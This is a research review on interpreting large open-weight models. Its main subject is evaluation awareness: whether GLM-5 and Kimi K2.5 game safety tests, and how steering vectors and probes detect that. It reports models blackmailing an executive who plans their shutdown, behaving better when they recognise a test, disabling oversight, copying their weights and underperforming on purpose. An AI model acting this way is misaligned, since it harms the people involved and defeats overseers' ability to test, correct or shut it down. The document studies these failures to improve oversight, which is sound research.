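Removing ten of DeepSeek R1's roughly 15,000 experts destroyed its ability to reason and made it repeat itself endlessly. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably gave no answer to most questions. R1 still predicted ordinary text fairly well, whereas Qwen3's predictions got much worse. A researcher who checked only perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, could have missed most of the damage to R1.

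The intervention therefore has the same effect in a model 22 times as large, but there are two reasons to be careful about R1. First, five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token, while a typical routed expert processes only about 3% of tokens. Random removal would almost never pick a shared expert, so some of R1's collapse could come from losing any five shared experts. Removing a different group from the last layer, which included one shared expert, did not cause repetition. This is some evidence against that explanation, but a better control would remove five other shared experts from the middle layers.

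Second, the count of ten super experts in R1 is somewhat arbitrary. In Qwen3-30B, the third-largest expert output was 430 and the fourth 63.5, so the three super experts stand out. In R1, the tenth-largest was 67, just above the cut-off of 61.6. Su and colleagues checked that the choice of cut-off made no difference for three smaller models, but they didn't check this for R1.

They also tested the link to attention sinks only on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, where removing the super experts reduced attention to the first token by about 90% in most layers. The same plausibly happens in R1, but the process is unlikely to be identical because R1's super experts start in much later layers and spread over more than a third of its depth.

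Some developers now try to prevent attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that Meituan trained LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter MoE model, with extra penalties to suppress sinks and extreme activations. If researchers find neither in that model, that would be evidence that the penalties worked, but little evidence about the effect of size.

OpenAI took another approach with gpt-oss. Each attention head has a learned number b that competes with the tokens for attention:

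wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

When no token is relevant to an attention head, b can take most of the attention weight, which reduces the need for a sink token. gpt-oss-120b should therefore have weaker sinks and fewer extreme activations, but there seems to be no published measurement. The model's weights take up about 60 GB, so a single H100 would be enough to check.

### Why a failed replication is hard to interpret

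Few published studies report small-model findings that clearly fail at this size. The best example is probably Goodfire's finding that steering R1 from the first token of its response doesn't work, although it works in other models. Other failures may be unpublished because a null result on a huge model is hard to interpret.

One problem is that the right layer for a probe varies between models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* used deception probes at layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B (28% of the way through), layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B (56%) and layer 47 of 64 in Qwen3-32B (73%). The probes' training prompts also differed, so the model may not be the only cause. But someone who copied Llama's relative depth to Qwen3-32B would have used layer 18 and might have concluded that the probe doesn't work. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the best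 depth also depends on the type of lie.

Steering has the same problem. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to steer two small models from "London" towards "Paris". Steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had no effect on either model, but steering worked at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and at layer 13 in OLMo-2-1B. Billa could predict the right layer fairly well from how often the logit lens already gave the correct answer at each layer. This check needs no training and would take little compute on a large model, but Billa tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

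Testing all 126 layers of Llama-3.1-405B at the usual 5% significance level would produce about six apparent effects by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this makes real effects harder to detect unless the researcher also uses more prompts. If an intervention changes 5% of answers, there is a 60% chance that no answer will change in a study with 10 prompts, compared with 2% in a study with 80.

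The method may also be too weak. Cooney and others (2026) found that probes could not detect a model's hidden goal, but Hollinsworth and colleagues succeeded in the same setting with more varied training data and more powerful probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* examines such failures by training a new probe on half of the test data and scoring it on the other half. If the new probe succeeds where the original failed, the information is there and the original probe didn't transfer. If both fail, the model may not represent the property at that layer, at least not linearly.

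Finally, large and small models differ in more than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit in six models and found that the type of attention predicted a circuit's shape better than the number of parameters did. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their computation, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads cleanly broke the circuits. In models with standard attention, circuits were more spread out and harder to disable. Pythia and GPT-J use standard attention, Llama-3.1-405B uses grouped-query attention, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use a third design that compresses what each token stores. If a circuit found in Pythia looks different in DeepSeek-V3, the cause could be size, attention type, mixture-of-experts layers or training data.

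Researchers can use the Qwen3 family to help separate the effects of model size from those of the mixture-of-experts (MoE) architecture. Qwen3-32B is dense and Qwen3-30B-A3B is an MoE model of nearly the same total size, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from the number of stored parameters. Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have the same number of experts per layer and use the same number per token, so comparing them mostly isolates size. A finding that holds in all three models has a good chance of holding in other large MoE models. If it fails only in Qwen3-235B, size is the likely reason.

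## Evaluation awareness in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

For most findings in the previous section, researchers started with a small model and then checked a larger one. That order doesn't suit evaluation awareness, because many smaller models show little sign of recognising tests, and researchers can't study whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour if the model doesn't recognise it. Evaluation gaming is when a model behaves differently because it identifies a situation as a test. This may make the model look safer in tests than it is in use.

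### Awareness with and without a change in behaviour

Read and others (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, tested open-weight models for evaluation gaming with honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. One is the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment tests. The model handles email for a fictional company and learns that an executive plans to shut the model down. It also learns that he is having an affair, which it could threaten to reveal.

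GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, showed signs of gaming the honeypots. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, showed awareness of being tested without a matching change in behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, it mentioned that it might be in a test in about 25% of runs, and it resorted to blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others. The team did not find the same patterns in smaller models.

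A comparison like this needs plenty of runs of both kinds. If about half of all runs end in blackmail, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs with and without a mention of testing. With 1,000 runs and a mention rate of 25%, the margin is 7 percentage points. With a mention rate of 1%, the first group would contain only ten runs and the margin would be 31 points. A model that almost never mentions tests therefore can't show whether mentioning them matters, unless researchers run it an enormous number of times.

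*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed several open-weight models on agentic misalignment scenarios and found almost no verbalized evaluation awareness in most of them. Kimi K2.5 showed the most. The plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the scenario did. Even in capable models, awareness disappeared when the researchers removed from the system prompt metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking. Some of the awareness attributed to a model may therefore come from its prompt. In another group's scenario, which involved emails about funding, Kimi K2.5's rate of verbalized awareness was only about 7%.

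Model size alone is also a poor guide to evaluation awareness. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) had a judge model read Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning. The judge found a remark about the intention to test the model in 13.5% of its Agentic Misalignment runs. That is about half of Kimi K2.5's rate, though the two judges may have had different standards. Looking for evaluation gaming may be much cheaper in Qwen3.5-27B than in GLM-5.

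Figures for the successors of the two large models support the same conclusion. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Singapore lab Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 an evaluation-awareness score of 60% on its version of Anthropic's test, GLM 5.1 a score of 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, although V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is the largest of the three. The article says that the score counts cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its response, but also that V4 Pro recognised the test and couldn't act on this consistently. The three scores therefore don't separate recognising a test from gaming it.

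Models show evaluation awareness less often on more ordinary tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave fifteen models tasks with hints about someone's preferences, and eleven treated the task as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition. Kimi K2.6 exceeded 5% when the hint was in the user's message but not when it came from a tool. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B went just over 5% in one condition.

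### Does mentioning a test change the answer?

Comparing runs with and without a mention of testing can't show whether the mention changes the model's behaviour, because more careful reasoning might make the model more likely both to mention a test and to avoid blackmail. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, therefore edited the reasoning itself. They studied eight open-weight models with 32 billion to about a trillion parameters, including GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek R1. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

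In one experiment, the researchers inserted a sentence about being evaluated into reasoning that did not mention evaluation, then let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a sentence that also reflected on the reasoning but was unrelated to evaluation. In another experiment, they cut the reasoning off just before its first mention of a test and resampled until the model finished without mentioning one. They measured the change in the distribution of answers with Cohen's ω, for which 0.1 is conventionally considered small and 0.3 medium.

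Inserting the sentence about a third of the way through had almost no effect (ω of at most 0.06 on any benchmark, averaged over the models). Removing natural mentions had a small effect, with ω up to 0.12. Inserting the sentence at the very start had a larger effect on political questions, making noncommittal answers 11.3 percentage points more common. Knecht and colleagues infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. The effects differed widely between some models. With the later insertion, gpt-oss-120b (117 billion parameters) moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers, while other models that shifted became more noncommittal.

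On the alignment benchmark, nothing changed in any model, including GLM-5. This is compatible with the signs of gaming in GLM-5, because the models rarely chose misaligned answers on this benchmark in the first place, so awareness had little room to improve their behaviour. Inserting a sentence also may not change whether a model recognises the test, since the model may ignore a sentence it wouldn't have written, or may have already recognised the test without saying so. When Knecht and colleagues tried to remove mentions of testing, the models often wrote new ones, and many attempts reached the limit of 20 resamples. This suggests that something in the activations kept producing these mentions.

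### Repeating Anthropic's steering experiment on GLM-5

Researchers need access to a model's activations to change what it recognises and not just what it writes. Anthropic has this access to its own closed models and has used it in safety assessments. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes an early example, in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SAE features and with vectors that contrasted fiction with reality.

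In preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the outside testing organisation Apollo Research saw so much spoken awareness of being tested that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of its own steering results. Suppressing a vector that contrasted testing with conversation reduced spoken awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing random vectors as a control had smaller effects. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on its recognising the tests.

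Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this on Claude, but the UK team repeated the method on GLM-5 with the blackmail scenario. Each vector comes from a pair of contrasting texts, such as one that describes an evaluation and one that describes real deployment. The team ran both texts through the model and took the difference in activations at every layer ℓ:

v_ℓ = h_ℓ(deployment) − h_ℓ(evaluation)

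The researchers then added αv_ℓ at all layers at once during the blackmail scenario. A positive α should make the situation look more like deployment. If GLM-5 avoids blackmail partly because it recognises a test, it should then blackmail more often.

Strong steering can also break a model, so the team checked performance on the MATH problems and on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. These checks can detect a general loss of ability, but not a side effect that makes a model more willing to threaten someone while leaving mathematics and tool use intact.

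The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation or alignment. One pair described a woman placing a book on the bottom or top shelf. The vector from this pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness, according to Smith in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. GLM-5 typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it did not, and it often stated that it was in an evaluation.

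Stronger steering didn't always have a stronger effect, and sometimes the effect reversed. Smith also reports that one vector could reduce spoken awareness while also reducing misbehaviour in the runs where GLM-5 didn't mention a test. If hidden gaming were the whole explanation, less awareness should have led to more misbehaviour.

### What the bookshelf vector means for the result on Claude

The effect of a steering vector on blackmail has two parts:

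change in blackmail = g × (change in awareness) + δ

Here g is how strongly blackmail depends on awareness, which is what testers want to know, and δ is the vector's other effects on behaviour. If awareness restrains a model, g is negative. Anthropic's result is evidence of gaming only if δ is small. Its random vectors were meant to show that δ is small, since they have no intended meaning and should produce only side effects.

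The GLM-5 result suggests that random vectors can make δ look too small. Differences between the activations of real sentences lie in directions that the model uses, while a random vector is spread over all 6,144 dimensions of GLM-5's residual stream. If, for example, later layers responded mainly to 300 of those dimensions, the part of a random vector within them would be about 22% of its full length on average (the square root of 300/6,144). The difference between two real sentences' activations could lie almost entirely within them. Two vectors of equal length may therefore affect the model by very different amounts.

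Steering at every layer can widen this gap. Steering all 78 layers of GLM-5 adds a total of α(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₇₈), not counting the model's own response to the steering. If the vectors all have the same length and direction, their sum is 78 times as long as one vector. If they have the same length but a new random direction at each layer, they partly cancel, and the sum is about √78, or 8.8, times as long. Sentence vectors from neighbouring layers usually resemble each other, so their sum will tend to be much longer than that of a control that uses a new random vector at each layer.

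A comment on a steering experiment with a smaller model gives some support for this. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* steered Qwen3.6-27B at one layer with a vector contrasting automated with human grading. A commenter found that a random Gaussian vector left the scores near their unsteered level, while meaningful vectors moved them. Beating such a control shows only that a vector is more disruptive than noise.

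The bookshelf vector's effect on blackmail is harder to interpret because the vector also changed how often GLM-5 mentioned an evaluation. The vector may happen to overlap with GLM-5's representation of testing, in which case it isn't a neutral control and that effect might even be evidence of gaming. Or the vector may directly change GLM-5's decision about blackmail, and GLM-5 may then mention a test more often when it has decided against blackmail, much as Knecht and colleagues suggest models do.

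Researchers could start to separate these readings by measuring the overlap. If e is a unit vector for the evaluation direction, then

v′ = v − (v · e)e

is the bookshelf vector with that component removed. If steering with v′ still changes blackmail as much, the overlap with e wasn't responsible. The test is only as good as e, though, and GLM-5 may represent testing in several directions.

Anthropic's result is therefore weaker evidence that Claude was gaming tests than it first appears. Some of the increase in misbehaviour may come from side effects of steering. The increase could also understate the gaming, because a vector that makes the model less aware of being tested may have some other effect that improves its behaviour. Steering therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much a model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests. This doesn't show that Claude wasn't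 gaming. Smith reports that the UK team thinks Anthropic's experiments probably do reveal real gaming, but asks for more work before anyone relies on them.

The results on Kimi K2.5 are another reason for caution. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried nine contrasts on the model, four of them copied from Anthropic's reports on Claude. Only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new contrast, which nudged the model to consider whether it was in a test, raised or lowered awareness as intended but reduced harm at every strength. The paper takes this as a sign that the vector captures awareness rather than harmfulness. But harm fell whether awareness rose or fell, so awareness can't be the only cause, and δ must matter here too.

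Models may also be able to detect steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect an added vector and identify its concept, and the best detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training. This doesn't show that GLM-5 or Claude can do so without such training. If either could, steering might itself reveal to the model that it is being tested.

### A better control

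The most useful control would be a large set of vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, with the same lengths as the evaluation vector at each layer and the same scores on the capability checks. Together they would show how much an arbitrary but meaningful push changes blackmail. If k of N control vectors have at least as large an effect as the evaluation vector, the probability of ranking that high by chance is

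p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

A single bookshelf vector is enough to show that the problem exists, but not to measure it. Reaching the usual 5% significance level takes at least 19 controls, even if the evaluation vector beats all of them.

Building the evaluation vector many times from different wordings would also help. Suppose unrelated vectors typically change the blackmail rate by 20 percentage points (root-mean-square) in either direction, and one evaluation vector raises it by 30. That is 1.5 times the typical side effect and could easily be chance. If nine differently worded evaluation vectors raised the rate by 30 points on average, and their side effects were independent, the typical side effect of the average would be 20/√9, or 6.7 points. The result would then be much more convincing. In practice the side effects won't be fully independent, because sentences about tests have a lot in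 common. The automated-grading vector for Qwen3.6-27B averaged 270 pairs, each with a task in the prompt, which should reduce the influence of any one sentence.

Changing one side of the contrast at a time can show what a vector does. A commenter on that experiment kept the human-grading side but replaced the automated-grading side with no statement about grading. The results in the agentic scenarios suggested that the original vector had made Qwen3.6-27B behave worse mainly by introducing the idea of an automated grader, rather than by removing the idea of a human one. Testers could use the same method to find out whether a deployment vector works by adding signs of deployment or by removing signs of a test.

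Researchers could also test whether a vector for a rival concept has the same effect. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) applies this test to ethics. For GLM-5, the rival could be a vector for fiction, suspicion or formal instructions. If these changed blackmail rates as much as the evaluation vector did, labeling that vector "evaluation" would add little information.

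A model's behavior also seems to depend on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted Qwen3-32B's remarks about being tested by whether the model suspected a test of its capabilities or of its boundaries. On requests from the FORTRESS dataset, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a capability test. A vector that suppresses awareness in general acts on both suspicions, and the effects may partly cancel. On GLM-5, the UK team tried two vectors that changed the apparent purpose of the test instead of suppressing awareness of it. Early results suggest that they may work at least as well as the usual suppression vectors.

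### Reading awareness from activations

A reliable probe would let testers measure evaluation awareness without steering. They need one because models can recognise tests without mentioning them. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. However, Opus 4.6 mentioned them unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

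Many probes use pairs of contrasting prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, in which Tim Hua and others trained a model to behave differently in tests and then used steering to suppress this behavior. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 such pairs to build probes for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, every probe distinguished benchmark questions from real user conversations with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance.

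The same probes barely predicted when a model would mention a test. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the probe's score and a judge's rating of stated awareness stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. This is partly because at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, which left little to predict. The probe may also detect a kind of text more than a belief about being tested, since in the Olmo3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) it already worked to some extent before any assistant training.

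Steering along the probe's direction made some models mention tests more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating rose by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B but only by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Heidari and colleagues steered only along this direction, so an unrelated vector, such as one for bookshelves, might have had the same effect.

The best layer to probe for evaluation awareness also seems to depend on model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) covers 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families, all with at most 90 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer was late in the smaller models and early in the larger ones. Heidari and colleagues' largest model, with 49 billion parameters, fits this pattern, since a probe on the last token worked only in the earliest layers. But when they averaged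 over all tokens, the middle layers worked too, so part of the shift may come from which token positions researchers read.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) reports a power law linking probe-measured awareness to model size in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. GLM-5 is more than ten times the size of the largest and has a mixture-of-experts design, so this trend is not a safe basis for choosing a layer or predicting GLM-5's awareness.

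All these probes lack a label showing whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues created one by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents. The documents describe a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it added the sign to 5.0% of answers by default and to 94.3% when the prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. When the prompt said the interaction wasn't an evaluation, the rate was below 1% on every dataset.

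They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. The table gives the median AUC over four benchmarks for predictions from activations just before the model began to reason.

| Method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Four probes from contrasting prompts | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Best probe trained on reasoning that mentions tests | 0.661 |
| Best Jacobian lens readout | 0.717 |
| Best activation oracle readout | 0.632 |

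An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The last three figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of several, chosen on the same benchmarks.

The probe built from Hua et al.'s 16 pairs had a median AUC of 0.485, no better than guessing. Yet steering along the same direction raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. A direction can therefore change behaviour that depends on awareness without being a good measure of awareness, so successful steering isn't evidence that a vector represents what its name suggests.

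In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams show that being tested can change a model's behaviour even when the model never mentions the test. They used models trained to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. After they resampled the reasoning until no mention of a test remained, a Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often.

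Purpose-trained models may not recognise evaluations in the same situations as GLM-5. Donnelly and colleagues' model mainly recognises exam-style questions. In Agentic Misalignment scenarios, it added the sign it was trained to give in only 0.2% of answers, and in 0.4% when the prompt said that it was an evaluation. To test probes for the situation in which GLM-5 showed signs of gaming, researchers would need a model trained to give the same kind of signal during long tasks with tools and email.

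## What results on open models say about closed ones

The UK team steered GLM-5 with a sentence about a bookshelf to learn something about Claude. This inference assumes, roughly, that the two models have similar capabilities, designs and training. If they do, a mechanism in the open model probably exists in the closed one too. None of these assumptions is certain to hold, and the one about training is the weakest.

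### How far behind open models are

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The 7-month figure comes from simulated company networks, which a model has to attack in many steps. GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 on these networks, and that model was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used few networks.

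Broader measures give similar gaps. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. For cybersecurity alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a larger figure for GLM-5.3. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates GLM-5.2's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. CAISI found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The newest comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts back from the day a model's weights came out to the day a closed model first reached the same score.

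| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| Barry | cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | general index | average of the leaders | 4 months |
| CAISI | overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Digital Watch | overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
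| Raschka | general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | general index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These lags are between models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag also grows by a day every day until the next open release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

The open models that researchers have examined often trail closed models by more than the leading open models do. Anthropic ran its steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and the UK team repeated the method on GLM-5, released the same month. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.6 at 155.3 and GLM-5 at 146.6. That gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it puts GLM-5 at about the level of OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points, but GLM-5 was still the weaker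 model.

Models with equal benchmark scores can also differ in ability. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 got 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 90.9%. But on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 got 41.7% and Opus 4.8 got 60.7%. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that open models generalise less well than their benchmark scores suggest, and that Moonshot AI may have tuned Kimi K3 towards popular benchmarks. If so, two models with the same score may solve the questions differently, and the open model's mechanism would be a poor guide to the closed one's.

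Some abilities of closed models can't be studied in an open model because the open model lacks them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest closed models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 managed none. Researchers therefore can't use Kimi K3 to study how a model plans such an attack, even if its average scores are close to those of closed models.

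### What is known about closed architectures

Developers of closed models publish little about their design. Google has said that several Gemini generations are mixture-of-experts models, but OpenAI left the size and architecture of GPT-4 out of its technical report. Epoch AI's dataset lists training compute for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 but not for Claude Opus 4.6, and it labels its entry for GPT-5 speculative.

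Outsiders try to fill the gap by working backwards from prices. The cost of serving a token rises with the number of active parameters, and

cost = price × (1 − profit margin)

But nobody outside the company knows the margin. At a given price, the cost is 2.5 times as high with a 50% margin as with an 80% margin, so the model might have 2.5 times as many active parameters. Differences in hardware and batch size widen the range. Such estimates may get the order of magnitude right, but they can't be used to infer the number of experts or the type of attention.

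Those details matter for interpretability. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, the type of attention predicted a circuit's shape better than the number of parameters did, and the *DBES* comparison found that expert specialisation depended more on model family than on size. In Anthropic's experiments, adding vectors to Claude's activations changed its behaviour, which suggests something like a residual stream. The experiments don't show whether Claude has one such stream, four as in DeepSeek V4, or a weighted average over blocks as in Kimi K3.

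The safest comparisons are probably between open and closed models from the same company. Epoch AI describes Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offers only as a service, as a model of about a trillion parameters in the same series as the open Qwen3-235B. A finding that holds in both Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B has a decent chance of holding in Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows which design choices the company was willing to publish in August 2025, but whether GPT-5 shares them is a guess.

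### Training on closed models' outputs

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's knowledge and abilities (Frontier Model Forum, *Adversarial Distillation*, 2026, an industry brief). Companies routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is about Chinese labs distilling American models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 3.4 million of these to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic says Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

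Anthropic made larger claims in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports allegations against seven labs, including Zhipu, and more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July alone. Moonshot allegedly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* attributes 151 million queries to Alibaba. US agencies named six Chinese firms in an advisory that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

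In September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). It had made the same two points in reply to the July accusation about Kimi K3, saying that Chinese companies had not distilled American models and that everyone distils, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported Anthropic's accusation in June.

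There is much less evidence about particular models than there is of heavy use. In July, a White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from an Anthropic model but did not explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Account records can show that a lab collected Claude's answers, but not how many of those answers went into a given release or what difference they made.

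Even so, the volumes are large enough to matter. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges come to 46 billion tokens. That would be only 0.14% of a pretraining run the size of DeepSeek V4's (32 trillion tokens), but it would be a very large dataset for post-training. Post-training shapes what a model writes about itself, its instructions and whether it is being tested, which is what studies of evaluation awareness examine.

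Suppose six open models all remark that a blackmail scenario looks like a test. If their developers had worked independently, this would be good evidence that capable models tend to develop the habit, and so that the next closed model will have it. If all six had learned the habit from Claude's transcripts, the six observations would be worth little more than one. A standard formula for correlated observations is

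effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two models. With six models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.7. Nobody knows the real correlation, which will differ from one behaviour to another.

Copying doesn't make the open models useless as evidence. A student that has copied a habit from Claude is a fairly good guide to what Claude does. It is a much worse guide to how Claude does it, because of what the student's training rewards. For text t₁, t₂, … that Claude wrote, training minimises

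loss = −Σ log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability for each token. The formula has no term for Claude's activations, so any internal process that produces the same text scores equally well. Claude might mention a test because it has represented the situation as one, while the student has only learned that such remarks tend to follow emails about an affair and a shutdown. Steering the student's activations would then reveal nothing about Claude's.

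A distilled model can also lack abilities that its teacher has. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results in writing exploits. This is plausible because a teacher that refuses such requests gives the student no examples to learn from. However, it is hard to test without Moonshot's training data.

Researchers could test how far copying a model's outputs also copies its internals, because DeepSeek has released both a teacher, R1, and a student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and the Llama model that the student started from is also public. They could run the same thousand texts through all three models, compute which pairs of texts each model represents as similar, and see whether training moved the student's pattern away from Llama's and towards R1's. Comparing similarities between texts works even though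 the models' activation vectors have different lengths. A large shift towards R1 would make distilled models more credible stand-ins for their teachers. It would also be some evidence about Claude and Kimi, though the result might not carry over because their architectures could differ more than R1's and Llama's do.

### Findings checked in both kinds of model

The most direct way to test whether findings transfer between open and closed models is to look in an open model for something researchers found in a closed one. An early success was induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reported in models that Anthropic had trained for research and never released. Later studies found heads with the same copying behaviour in Pythia and Llama 2. However, those closed models were tiny by today's standards, and the agreement covers the heads' behaviour but not the full circuit.

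So far, the evidence that open and closed models deceive in similar ways comes from their behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists four closed models (OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and the open Llama 3.1 405B as able to deceive in pursuit of a goal. Testers saw models in this group disable oversight, try to copy their own weights and deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Researchers can study the internals of Llama 3.1 405B when it deceives, but only the companies that built the closed models can check whether those models work the same way.

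Such a check needn't take a company much work. Anthropic could repeat the bookshelf control on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few more pairs of sentences and publish the rate of blackmail. If outsiders recorded their predictions in advance, based on the GLM-5 result, a handful of these comparisons would be better evidence of how well open models predict closed ones than any argument from benchmarks or architecture.

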